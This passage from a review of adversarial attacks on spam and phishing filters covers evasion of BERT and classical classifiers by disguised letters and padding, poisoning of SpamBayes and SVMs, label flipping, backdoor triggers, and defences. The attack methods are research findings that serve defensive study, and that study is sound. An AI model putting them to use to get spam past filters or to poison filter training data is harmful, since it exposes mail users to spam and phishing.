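Salman and colleagues tested evasion with text messages. They trained a support vector machine, a random forest and LightGBM (the last two combine many decision trees) on bags of words from a collection of 67,010 messages, 39% of them spam, and compared them with neural models including BERT. On 10,000 unaltered test messages, the support vector machine classified 95.2% correctly and BERT 99.3%. They then altered 300 spam messages by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing a letter in common spam words, splitting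 such words with a space, substituting similar words, adding invisible characters, or replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.

All three word-count classifiers recognised fewer than 20% of the spam under each of these attacks. BERT still caught 94% after added spaces and 97% after inserted letters, but only 41% when look-alike letters replaced the originals. Part of the difference arises because BERT splits words into pieces. A misspelled word often keeps some familiar pieces, while a Cyrillic letter that looks Latin can break up the whole word.

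The single-character edits are convincing as attacks because a person can still read the message. Salman and colleagues also tested delivery by sending ten messages of each hidden type to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but text with its display order reversed did not. Substituting similar words is a less convincing attack. Roth and colleagues note that in some of the word embeddings attackers use to find substitutes, close neighbours include opposites such as "fast" and "slow".

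The amount of text the attack changed is less clear. The description allows one altered character in each spam keyword, while the accompanying formula seems to allow only one altered keyword per message. A fall from about 90% to under 20% fits the first reading better, since altering one keyword would rarely get a message with several others past the filter. Text messages are also short, so a filter that loses the few telling words in one has little other evidence to use. That may be why Ozkan and colleagues, in a study summarised by Hotoğlu and colleagues, got a different result with naive Bayes and support vector machines. In that study, splitting and disguising words had limited effects, while adding or substituting words severely reduced accuracy.

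The comparison with BERT is uneven because the edits targeted the 500 most frequent words in the spam, which are the words a bag-of-words classifier relies on most. The attacker also appears not to have adapted the edits to the individual neural models. One public BERT spam filter caught 89% of spam after letter insertions, up from 78% before, which couldn't happen if the attacker had kept only the edits that helped spam get through. Even so, the other six public neural filters in the study each lost between 32 and 45 percentage points when the attacker added spaces. One of them, based on the related model RoBERTa, fell from 99.7% to 17.6% with invisible characters. Not every neural filter is therefore as robust as the BERT model that Salman and colleagues trained themselves.

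Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, found a similar pattern for smishing, which is phishing by text message. Only 356 of their 27,037 English and Swahili messages were malicious, and about 71 of those were in the test set. They tested two tree-based models using TF-IDF features (a random forest and XGBoost), two multilingual relatives of BERT, and a smaller neural network. They did not test naive Bayes or a support vector machine. They measured the share of its F1 score that each model lost under attack. F1 combines the share of malicious messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were malicious. The table gives the losses at the highest attack intensity.

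| Classifier | Disguised letters | Altered spacing | Phrases switched between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| XGBoost | 99% | 91% | 25% |
| Smaller neural network | 49% | 72% | 27% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% | 3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% | 5% |

At the lowest intensity no classifier lost more than 6%, so the large losses depend on heavy editing. Google's Gemini language model altered the messages for the first three classifiers, and the researchers read a sample to check that people could still understand them.

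Chiuseni and colleagues tested the first three classifiers with generic edits, but for the two BERT relatives they altered only the 3, 6 or 10 word pieces to which the model gave the most attention. They chose this targeted attack because generic edits had reduced the BERT relatives' performance by less than 3% in preliminary tests. Comparing both groups under generic edits is fairer, and it widens the gap between them. Even the targeted attack doesn't measure the worst case, since attention is only a rough guide to which words determine the classification. The test set had so few malicious messages that small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between 99% and 15% is too large to be noise.

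Weak attacks can make a neural filter look safer than it is. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) applied a fixed sequence of mild edits to a handful of spam texts, and none got past DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They describe the test as a controlled robustness check and do not claim that the filter is secure. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) reported that GPT-4 withstood a range of altered spam texts without any special training, but it tested only large language models.

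### Ready-made edits and false alarms

Padding works against neural filters too. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that inserting "magic words" or whole sentences into spam caused BERT and GPT-2 to miss it, in some cases all of it. Sentences worked slightly better than single words. The tests didn't include a classical model, so they don't show whether naive Bayes would have needed more or less padding.

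In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) compared an older method, logistic regression with TF-IDF features, with a newer one, DistilBERT, and found almost no difference in overall accuracy. They trained both on emails from the same six collections, which held 82,255 emails, but hardware limits restricted DistilBERT to a slightly smaller share. They then tested both on 275 emails that other researchers had altered with four standard attack programs, some of which change words and some characters. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 64.0% for logistic regression and from 99.0% to 63.6% for DistilBERT, leaving a gap of one email. They did not test naive Bayes or a support vector machine.

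Most of the lost accuracy has nothing to do with phishing getting through. The two kinds of error came out as follows.

| Classifier | Phishing missed (of 163) | Legitimate mail flagged (of 112) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 21 | 78 |
| DistilBERT | 15 | 85 |

Both classifiers still caught about nine in ten phishing emails after these edits, so a phisher would gain little from making them. On ordinary mail, both had flagged fewer than 2% of legitimate emails.

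The edits are only one possible cause of that jump. The 275 emails came from outside the training collections, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi didn't score the unaltered originals, so the effect of the edits can't be separated from the effect of unfamiliar mail. The equal scores also don't establish equal robustness. Nobody had tuned the edits to either classifier, and the two made different mistakes, with 24 emails that only logistic regression got wrong and 25 that only DistilBERT did. Deliberately altering legitimate mail makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to overwhelm a filter's owner with false alarms, and that attacker would need access to other people's messages before they arrived.

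## Experiments that simulate poisoning

Researchers simulate poisoning by planting examples in the training data, retraining the classifier, and testing it on ordinary messages. The damage depends on how many examples the attacker can plant, what those examples may contain, and who labels them.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, one of the two filters that Wittel and Wu had tried to evade with padding. Nelson's group chose it because it relies entirely on learned word scores and was popular, with more than 700,000 downloads.

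SpamBayes splits the headers and body of each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and notes only which tokens are present. For each token w it works out p, the share of training spam that contains w, and q, the share of training ham that contains it. The token's raw score is p/(p + q), which is 1 for a token found only in spam and 0 for one found only in ham. A smoothing step then pulls the scores of rare tokens toward a neutral value:

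f(w) = [s·x + N(w) · p/(p + q)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the neutral value, and s is the weight given to x. With the default settings of x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word seen only once, in ham, scores 0.25 instead of 0.

To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, skipping any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests. For n tokens,

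A = 1 − F(−2 Σ log f(w))

B = 1 − F(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w)))

score = (1 + A − B)/2

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. A is close to 1 when the tokens point to spam, and B is close to 1 when they point to ham. The verdict is ham for a score up to 0.15, spam for a score above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. In the four-word filter, "cheap mortgage" scores 0.97 and "meeting attached" scores 0.03. A message with all four words scores 0.49, so SpamBayes would mark the padded spam as unsure.

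Nelson and colleagues consider ham marked unsure nearly as bad as ham marked spam. The user has to either search a second folder for it or keep all unsure mail in the inbox, including the spam.

### Mailing the dictionary

The attacker in this study can send email to the victim but can't control how the victim labels it. Nelson and colleagues assume that the victim, typically an organisation with one filter for everybody, retrains the filter regularly and that every attack message enters the training data as spam. The labelling assumption is modest because the attack messages really are spam and a careful user would label them that way. The attacker can write anything in the body but doesn't control the headers. The attacker aims to get so much ham blocked that users switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

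Nelson and colleagues looked for the attack message that would most increase the expected score of the victim's next legitimate email. Adding one word to the attack doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Each extra word can therefore only help the attack, so the best attack message contains every possible token. This argument is approximate, because a word whose score changes may drop out of the 150 that SpamBayes uses. Nobody can send such a message, but an attacker who knows only the victim's language can send a dictionary instead.

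The smoothing formula helps show why a few such messages can have a large effect. Suppose the clean training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the attacker adds 101 copies of the dictionary. The table gives the scores of three words that had never appeared in spam.

| Ham messages containing the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
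| 500 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

The word that appeared in 500 ham messages still indicates ham, but the other two now indicate spam. Many of the words that mark an email as legitimate, such as technical terms and a particular office's jargon, are among the rarer ones.

Nelson and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages and is based on emails that became public in the Enron trial. They used a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version simulated the ideal message with every token, one used the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and one used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts.

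When 101 attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. The ideal attack quickly led the filter to classify all ham as spam. The word lists were presumably less effective than the ideal attack because they mostly miss tokens such as names, numbers and header fields. None of the attacks had much effect on the classification of spam.

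The 1% figure counts messages, but the attack is much larger by volume. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the full set, the Usenet list added about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original mail contained, and the Aspell dictionary added 7 times as many. Those ratios imply that an ordinary message had about 290 tokens, so each Usenet attack message was as long as about 300 ordinary ones. Mason (2008), the creator of SpamAssassin, raised this point in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. An attacker could respond by splitting the list into ten parts of 9,000 words, but would then need about 1,010 messages to add every word 101 times.

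The result may not carry over to every naive Bayes filter. SpamBayes counts the messages that contain each word, so a 90,000-word email raises each listed word's count by one. The Bernoulli version also counts messages and should respond similarly. The multinomial version divides by the total number of words in the spam, and 101 copies of the Usenet list would make that total about seven times as large. The weights of words already common in spam would then fall by about 2, so the attack might let spam through as well as block ham. Nelson and colleagues did not test a multinomial filter. They expected similar results for Bogofilter and the learned part of SpamAssassin, which use nearly the same algorithm as SpamBayes, although SpamAssassin's other tests would soften the effect.

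### Blocking one chosen message

An attacker who can guess what a particular email will say doesn't need to send the whole dictionary. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once the filter has learned from this spam, the bid looks like spam too. They call this the focused attack, and it is the best attack on a known message for the same reason that the dictionary attack is the best on unknown ones.

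"Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter" (Nelson et al., 2008) simulated a poisoning attack meant to make the SpamBayes filter block a particular legitimate message. The experiment used a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets. The attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and put the correct guesses into every attack message. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time.

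The attack can succeed with so few correct guesses because the guessed words gain many more points than the other words lose. The other words lose a little because each attack message adds to the total amount of spam without adding to their counts, which lowers p.

*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, reports a larger version of the experiment, with 200 runs and much stronger results. When the attacker knew half of the target's words and sent 300 messages, every target changed classification, and three quarters went to spam. With 100 messages, the attack succeeded nearly every time, compared with 32% in the paper. Barreno gave the attacker a fixed share of the target's words instead of a random one, but that change seems too small to explain the gap. The thesis also gives the inbox size as 5,000 in one place and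 10,000 in another. It is therefore safer to conclude that a few hundred well-aimed messages can often block an email than to rely on any exact success rate. The results for the dictionary attack vary less, and the size of the training set and its share of spam made little difference.

A third attack gets spam into the inbox. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) reports that it works against SpamBayes, but only if the victim files the attacker's messages as ham. These messages can combine harmless text with the kind of headers that the later spam will carry, so that the filter learns to associate those headers with ham. Huang and colleagues considered this kind of attack unrealistic against most personal filters.

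### Steering a support vector machine with one example

Word counting makes SpamBayes easy to poison by reasoning alone. Against a support vector machine, the attacker has to work out how the whole boundary will move when a new example arrives. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way to do this by following a gradient. Their attack has four steps:

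1. Copy an example from one class and reverse its label. In spam filtering, this could mean copying a ham message and labelling it spam.
2. Train the support vector machine on the clean data plus this example.
3. Calculate which small change to the example would most increase the total hinge loss on a separate validation set.
4. Make that change, update the machine, and repeat until the loss almost stops rising.

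The third step is the difficult one. The score of a message x is still

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

where K is the kernel, but the sum now includes the planted example. Changing the planted example alters its similarity to x, which is easy to calculate. It also alters the coefficients α of the other examples and the constant b, because the machine has to find a new optimum.

These changes can be predicted from two conditions that hold at the optimum. Every support vector exactly on the margin satisfies y·f(x) = 1, and the sum of all the αy is zero. Both conditions must still hold after a tiny change to the planted example, which gives one equation for each support vector on the margin, plus one more. These are just enough to solve for the changes in those support vectors' coefficients and in b. The equations apply only while every example stays in the same position relative to the margin (on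 it, inside it, or safely beyond it), so the attack has to move in small steps. If the planted example starts too close to the class named by its false label, it may end up safely beyond the margin, where its coefficient is zero and the attack stalls.

The method needs only the kernel's gradient, so it also works for nonlinear decision boundaries, and it produces an actual input. Earlier attacks on kernel machines found a harmful point in the kernel's feature space, which an attacker might not be able to turn into a real example.

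Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, using linear support vector machines trained on only 100 images to tell 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s, or 4s from 0s. In the runs they show in detail, planting a single image (1% of the clean set) raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The finished attack did much more damage than the label flip it started from. It also visibly changed the image, giving a 7 labelled as a 1 a straighter foot, so that it began to resemble a 1. The average error kept rising as they planted more images, but results varied widely from run to run.

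Spam filters train on far more than 100 examples, and the influence of any one example should shrink as the training set grows, since the SVM parameter C limits its coefficient. Pixels can also take fractional values, which word counts can't. In the closest comparable experiment on text, Steinhardt and colleagues needed hundreds of planted examples to roughly double the error on film reviews.

The simulated attacker also knows all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. They suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. The choice of label is less of an obstacle because the method works with either one. An attacker whose mail is always labeled spam could start from a copy of a legitimate message.

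### Changing only the labels

Attackers who can change labels but can't write new messages do surprisingly little harm if they choose the labels at random. Suppose someone flips the labels of ten random spam messages and ten random ham messages in the four-word filter's training data, 10% of the total. On average, the weight of "cheap" falls from +2.48 to +1.65 and that of "meeting" moves from −2.71 to −1.73. Every weight moves toward zero but keeps its sign. The filter still blocks "cheap mortgage", with a score of +3.21, and passes "cheap meeting attached", with a score of −1.65.

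Ten well-chosen label flips have a larger effect than twenty random ones. Suppose the attacker relabels ten ham messages as spam, choosing messages that contain both "meeting" and "attached" but not "cheap". The score of "cheap meeting attached" then rises from −2.53 to +0.13, and the filter blocks the message.

An attacker can target a support vector machine by flipping the labels that most increase its loss. A ham message that scores −3 has no hinge loss, but relabelling it as spam gives it a loss of 4, and the boundary shifts to reduce that loss. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, cite two studies of deliberate flips. Xiao and colleagues attacked linear and nonlinear support vector machines on artificial and real data. Paudice and colleagues found that flips did significant damage on three datasets, including SpamBase, a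 set of emails reduced mostly to word frequencies.

Most recent measurements flip labels at random and use data other than text. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three classifiers on 8,000 images from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with ten classes. They gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

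| Classifier | Images | Clean accuracy (%) | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Digits | 84.00 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Logistic regression | Digits | 90.05 | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Random forest | Digits | 94.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Linear support vector machine | Clothing | 76.65 | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Logistic regression | Clothing | 82.95 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
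| Random forest | Clothing | 84.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Both linear classifiers lost accuracy at every rate of label flipping, while the random forest lost almost none. The support vector machine was slightly more accurate on clothing with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%, probably by chance, since Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed. It was the least accurate classifier on clean data, so some of its weakness may come from how they set it up.

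Bhargava and Stamp found the opposite ranking for malware. They classified 8,054 malicious programs into seven families, using TF-IDF features computed from the names of machine instructions instead of words. The support vector machine was about 96% accurate on clean data and lost almost no accuracy until more than 60% of the training labels were wrong. The random forest started out more accurate, but its accuracy declined steadily.

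A tolerance of 60% is possible only because there were seven families. If the flipped labels spread evenly over the other six, the true label remains the most common for each family until six in seven labels are wrong. With only two classes, such as spam and ham, the false labels outnumber the true ones as soon as more than half are flipped. Bhargava and Stamp also tested Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution within a class. It performed so badly on clean data that its results under attack are weak evidence about the versions used for text.

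Khan and Abusaqer also planted a backdoor, which is a trigger that makes a classifier choose the attacker's preferred class. They stamped a small white square on some training images and labelled the stamped images as class 0. With 5% of the training images altered, the linear support vector machine assigned 99.6% of stamped test digits to class 0, yet its accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 84.0% to 83.3%. The equivalent in a linear text classifier would be an invented good word. A spammer who could get messages containing it filed as ham could later add it to any spam. Checking the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail would not reveal the problem, because nobody else uses the word.

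### Poisoning the choice of words

Many text classifiers first choose which words to use, a step called feature selection, and an attacker can poison this choice as well. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, studied three methods that select features by fitting a linear function. Each one minimises

(1/n) Σ ½(w·x + b − y)² + λΩ(w)

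where λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. The method called LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so removes those words. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the elastic net uses a mixture of the two. To keep a fixed number of words, the user can take those with the largest weights.

The attack resembles the gradient attack on support vector machines. The attacker plants an example and adjusts it to make the same quantity as large as possible on the attacker's own copy of the data. The attacker's sum leaves out the planted example, but the selection method has to fit it along with the rest of the data. Xiao and colleagues considered one attacker who has the real training data and another who has only similar data. Both know the full list of features and the selection method.

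In tests on PDF malware, planted examples amounting to less than 5% of the training set made LASSO's feature selection close to random. LASSO may be especially vulnerable because it tends to keep only one of several features that carry the same information, so a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. Emails contain many groups of words that carry the same information, but Xiao and colleagues did not test the attack on text.

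They describe two ways to use such an attack against a filter without causing general errors. A spammer could try to keep certain words off the list because they appear often in the spammer's own messages. The spammer could also try to get the filter to select words that are easy to add or remove later, which would reduce the effort needed for evasion.

### What the attacker must control

The experiments differ widely in the access they give the attacker.

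| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | The victim's language | The text of about 1% of training messages, all filed as spam | Email |
| Focused | Some words of one future email | The text of a few hundred messages, all filed as spam | Email |
| Gradient attack on a support vector machine | The training data and the algorithm | The content and label of one or more examples | Digits |
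| Random label flips | Nothing | The labels of 5% or more of the training set | Images, malware |
| Backdoor | Nothing about the other examples | The content and label of 5% or more of the training set | Images |
| Feature selection | The features, the method, and the real or similar data | The content of under 5% of the training set | PDF files |

The two attacks that need the least access are also the ones that researchers tested on real email. Anyone who knows a victim's address can carry out a dictionary attack, whereas flipping labels requires access to the training process. Xiao and colleagues point out that some shared filters retrain on the labels their users supply, so a spammer with an account can send it messages and label them as spam or ham at will. The spammer's share of the training data then depends on how many other users supply labels and how many accounts the spammer can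 open.

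## Tests of defences against evasion

In most of the evasion experiments, the filters were trained only on ordinary mail. Researchers have tried to prepare filters for disguised spam by changing the training data, the training method, the list of words, or the way the filter processes a message. A defence that catches more disguised spam may also miss more ordinary spam or block more legitimate mail, so a useful test measures those errors too. It also includes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and plans around it.

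### Retraining on attacked mail

The simplest defence is to label some padded spam and retrain the filter. If the owner of the four-word filter adds five copies of "cheap mortgage meeting attached" to the training spam, the padded message's score rises from −0.22 to +1.57 and the filter blocks it. A colleague's note containing "cheap", "meeting" and "attached" scores −0.80 and still arrives. With twenty copies, the padded message scores +3.57, but the colleague's note scores +1.04 and goes to the spam folder. Retraining makes good words weaker evidence of legitimate mail, so the filter can also block legitimate messages that contain them.

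Lowd and Meek tried retraining after their Best-N word lists had cut blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and over 99% for maximum entropy. They split their 10,000 test messages in half, padded the spam in one half, and added that half to the 500,000 original training messages. Because 5,000 messages would have little effect among so many, they tried duplicating them up to 100 times. Against padded spam from the other half, the retrained naive Bayes filter blocked 1.4% more than it had blocked before any attack, and the maximum entropy filter blocked 0.15% less. Both filters also did slightly better than before on unpadded spam, perhaps because the added messages came from the same week as the test messages.

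The trial overstates the benefit of retraining for two reasons. Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test set. They also drew the padding for both halves from the same list of 1,000 words, so the retrained filter had already seen the attacker's vocabulary. They did not test an attacker who then looks for new words. Such an attacker would not need long, since their simpler search found 100 good words in under 1,000 test messages in more than 60% of runs. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

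Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) found much the same on a public collection in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*. They padded half of the training spam with only ten good words. Under the heaviest attack, naive Bayes and logistic regression then each caught about a third more spam than without the training padding, and a linear support vector machine caught 29% more. With 30 or more words of training padding, good words in a test message made the filters more likely to block it. But the padding again came from one list, and Jorgensen and colleagues warn that retraining works only if attackers keep using the same words. They also describe an earlier test by Webb and colleagues on about a million messages, in which mixing pieces of legitimate mail into spam cut the accuracy of four filters, including naive Bayes and a support vector machine,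 from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%. Training on such mixtures recovered some of the loss.

Labelling is most of the ongoing work in retraining. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call repeated retraining a weak solution because spammers adapt quickly, many new messages must be labelled, and paying a crowd to label them lets attackers supply false labels. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that saves some of this work by detecting when its own performance may be declining and retraining itself without human labels. On blog spam, this significantly reduced the number of retrainings. However, a filter that trains on its own classifications could also reinforce its mistakes.

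Lowd and Meek did not think that deliberately making the filter's verdicts unreliable would hinder the search for new words. If the filter reverses one verdict in ten at random, an attacker can send each test message three times and take the majority verdict, which is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Adding noise only near the threshold is worse, because the attacker can infer from inconsistent verdicts that the threshold is close. Both methods also cause extra errors on ordinary mail.

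### Judging a message in parts

To keep good words out of the same total as the sales pitch, Jorgensen and colleagues split each message into parts and treated the message as spam if any part was spam. This is called multiple-instance learning. The training labels apply to whole messages, and the method has to work out which part of a spam message is responsible. They used logistic regression to give each part a probability of being spam, and combined the parts as follows:

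P(message is ham) = P(part 1 is ham) × P(part 2 is ham) × …

In the four-word filter, the padded message splits into "cheap mortgage", with a score of +4.79, and "meeting attached", with a score of −5.01. These scores give the parts probabilities of 0.008 and 0.993 of being legitimate. Multiplying them gives the whole message a probability of about 0.008 of being legitimate, and adding more good words would barely change this. The same rule gives the colleague's note a 92% probability of being spam because of the word "cheap" alone. Using the old weights on separate parts would therefore block too much legitimate mail, so Jorgensen and colleagues trained new weights for the parts.

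They compared four ways to split a message:

- *Split-half* cuts the text in the middle, on the theory that spammers put their padding at the beginning or the end.
- *Split-term* sorts the words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups, using their frequencies in the training mail.
- *Split-projection* compares the message with a typical spam and a typical legitimate message, and keeps the component that points towards each.
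- *Split-subtraction* subtracts the average legitimate message to make one part, and the average spam to make the other.

The test used 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 spam corpus, divided into 11 batches in order of arrival. Each classifier used 500 words as features and was trained on one batch and tested on the next. The attacker added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. Only about a tenth of those words were among the classifier's features, so the heaviest attack added roughly 50 words that could affect the classification. The table gives the share of spam caught when 90% of the blocked mail was spam.

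| Classifier | Spam caught, no attack (%) | Spam caught, 500 words added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3 | 92.7 |
| Split-half | 97.2 | 67.3 |
| Split-projection | 93.8 | 60.7 |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4 | 56.5 |
| Logistic regression | 98.6 | 56.7 |
| Linear support vector machine | 98.4 | 53.1 |
| Multinomial naive Bayes | 98.4 | 50.0 |

Since half of the spam was padded, naive Bayes did about as well as a filter that catches all the ordinary spam and none of the padded spam. Only split-term withstood the padding. Split-subtraction failed because a linear score for "message minus average" equals the message's score minus a constant, so a good word lowers the scores of both parts by the same amount.

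Split-term did worse on unpadded spam, missing 3.7% of it, against 1.4% for logistic regression and 1.6% for the support vector machine. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of ignoring good words entirely. Logistic regression with only spammy words was immune to padding, but it never caught more than 72% of the spam. Legitimate words carry much of the evidence that separates the two classes, so ignoring them does more harm on most days than an attacker could.

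Jorgensen and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. Against split-half, they inserted three good words before and after every six words of the spam, so that both halves contained padding, and the share of spam caught fell from 67% to 51%. In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training mail and the chosen words, and added every good word on the list to every spam. The three ordinary classifiers then caught between 3% and 6% of spam. Split-term caught 74%, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the classifiers defeated for practical purposes. They did not test disguised words. This matters particularly for split-term, because its classification depends on the group of spammy words, and disguising those words removes them from the group.

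### Training for missing words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, designed a support vector machine for exactly that problem. During training, it assumes that an opponent will delete up to K words from each message, always choosing the words that do the most harm. For a given set of weights, these are easy to find: they are the K words that contribute most to the correct verdict. Training then minimises

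½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

where s is the combined contribution of those K words to the message's score, counted as positive when it favours the right class. (The constant b enters as a word that is always present and that the opponent may not delete.)

With K = 1, "cheap mortgage" still scores +2.30 after losing "cheap", so its hinge loss is zero. With K = 2, no words remain, so the score is 0 and the loss is 1. To reduce that loss, training has to put weight on other words that occur in the same spam. The weights are still a sum of the support vectors, but each message enters the sum with its most useful words partly blanked out, so a few words cannot dominate.

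Unlike the adversary in Xu and colleagues' theorem, this adversary has a separate budget for each message, though both can alter legitimate mail. Because it can only delete words, it is a good model of spammers who disguise a word, as in "ch3ap", but it does not cover those who add innocuous words such as "meeting attached".

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on two sets of email: SpamBase, with 4,601 emails and 57 features, and 5,000 messages from one researcher's mailbox, with 185 features. They trained on only 50 messages at a time to study cases where data are scarce. On SpamBase the method made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine even before any features were deleted. On the mailbox it did better with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, neither method beat giving every message the label of the larger class.

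The evidence that the method protects against spammers is weaker than its design suggests. Globerson and Roweis trained for the worst case but appear to have deleted features at random in the test, as they did in a test on images of digits. They also chose K on a separate set of messages with the same number of deletions as the test set, so the filter's owner knew the strength of the attack in advance. No attacker studied the trained filter and picked its most useful words to delete. The method also needs a lot of computation. Its number of variables grows with the number of messages times the number of words, and Globerson and Roweis thought about a thousand of each was feasible. Lowd and Meek's filters, with 500,000 messages and 290,000 features, would need about 145 billion variables.

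### Spreading the weight

Evening out the weights directly takes less computation and also makes a classifier less dependent on a few words, which in theory forces an attacker to change more of them. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed several methods. In one, called averaging, the defender trains a number of linear classifiers on the same messages, hides a different random set of words from each, and averages their weights. If "cheap" and "mortgage" usually appear together, a single classifier may put most of the weight on "cheap". When "cheap" is hidden, the classifier relies on "mortgage" instead, so the average gives weight to both. The result is still one linear classifier, so training takes longer but classifying messages does not.

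Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested averaging against an adaptive attack. They identified averaging as a version of the random subspace method and compared it with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the messages instead of a random set of words. The data were 40,000 emails from the TREC 2007 corpus, half for training and half for testing, with 20,000 words as features. The simulated attacker knew every weight of the filter it attacked and changed the words with the largest weights first.

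To measure evenness, they took the share F(k) of the total weight that belongs to the k heaviest words, ignoring signs, and calculated

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

for n words. E is 1 if all weights have the same size and 0 if a single word has all the weight. The single support vector machine had an E of 0.233. With 20 classifiers, averaging raised this to as much as 0.251 and bagging to as much as 0.274. Accuracy on ordinary mail did not suffer. By a measure that looks only at false positive rates up to 10%, and on which a perfect filter scores 0.1, the support vector machine scored 0.0993 and the combined classifiers between 0.0992 and 0.0997.

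Bagging made both the support vector machine and logistic regression harder to evade in every setting. Averaging helped logistic regression slightly, but only with more than five classifiers, and it never helped the support vector machine, even where it made the weights more uniform. With enough changed words, all the spam got past every filter. Changing fewer than 20 words lowered the performance of logistic regression, alone or combined, from about 0.099 to 0.08, though an attacker who ranked the words less accurately had to change more than 60.

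Even weights may be the wrong goal. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between E and the average number of words an attacker had to change. They suggest that E fails because it is calculated from the weights alone, without any information about the mail. For example, the four-word filter has weights of nearly equal size, with an E of 0.95, and an attacker needs two changes to disguise "cheap mortgage". If the owner raises the threshold to 4.5 to protect legitimate mail, E stays the same, but any single change is enough. A method that flattens the weights can also bring spam closer to the threshold.

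Demontis and colleagues built the limit on weights into the training of a support vector machine for detecting Android malware, with a fixed cap on the size of each weight. Their tests used features of apps, not words, so they give little evidence of how much a cap would harm the classification of email, where a rare word can be decisive. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* argues more generally that a penalty suited to the kind of attack, together with unequal costs for the two kinds of error, can drastically improve the security of a linear classifier.

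According to Biggio and colleagues, SpamAssassin's developers use a learning algorithm to get initial weights for the filter's tests, then adjust them by hand because they don't trust the learned values to withstand spammers.

### Choosing words with the attacker in mind

Feature selection, which attackers can poison, also decides which words an evading spammer has to deal with. Keeping only a few hundred words saves computation and can improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues proposed to choose words by two criteria at once. For a candidate set of words, they calculate

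G + λS

where G is the filter's accuracy without an attack, S is the average minimum number of words an attacker must change in a spam message, and λ sets the balance. Starting from an empty list, the method tries each remaining word in turn, trains a classifier, attacks it, and keeps the word that gives the highest total. It repeats this until the list is long enough.

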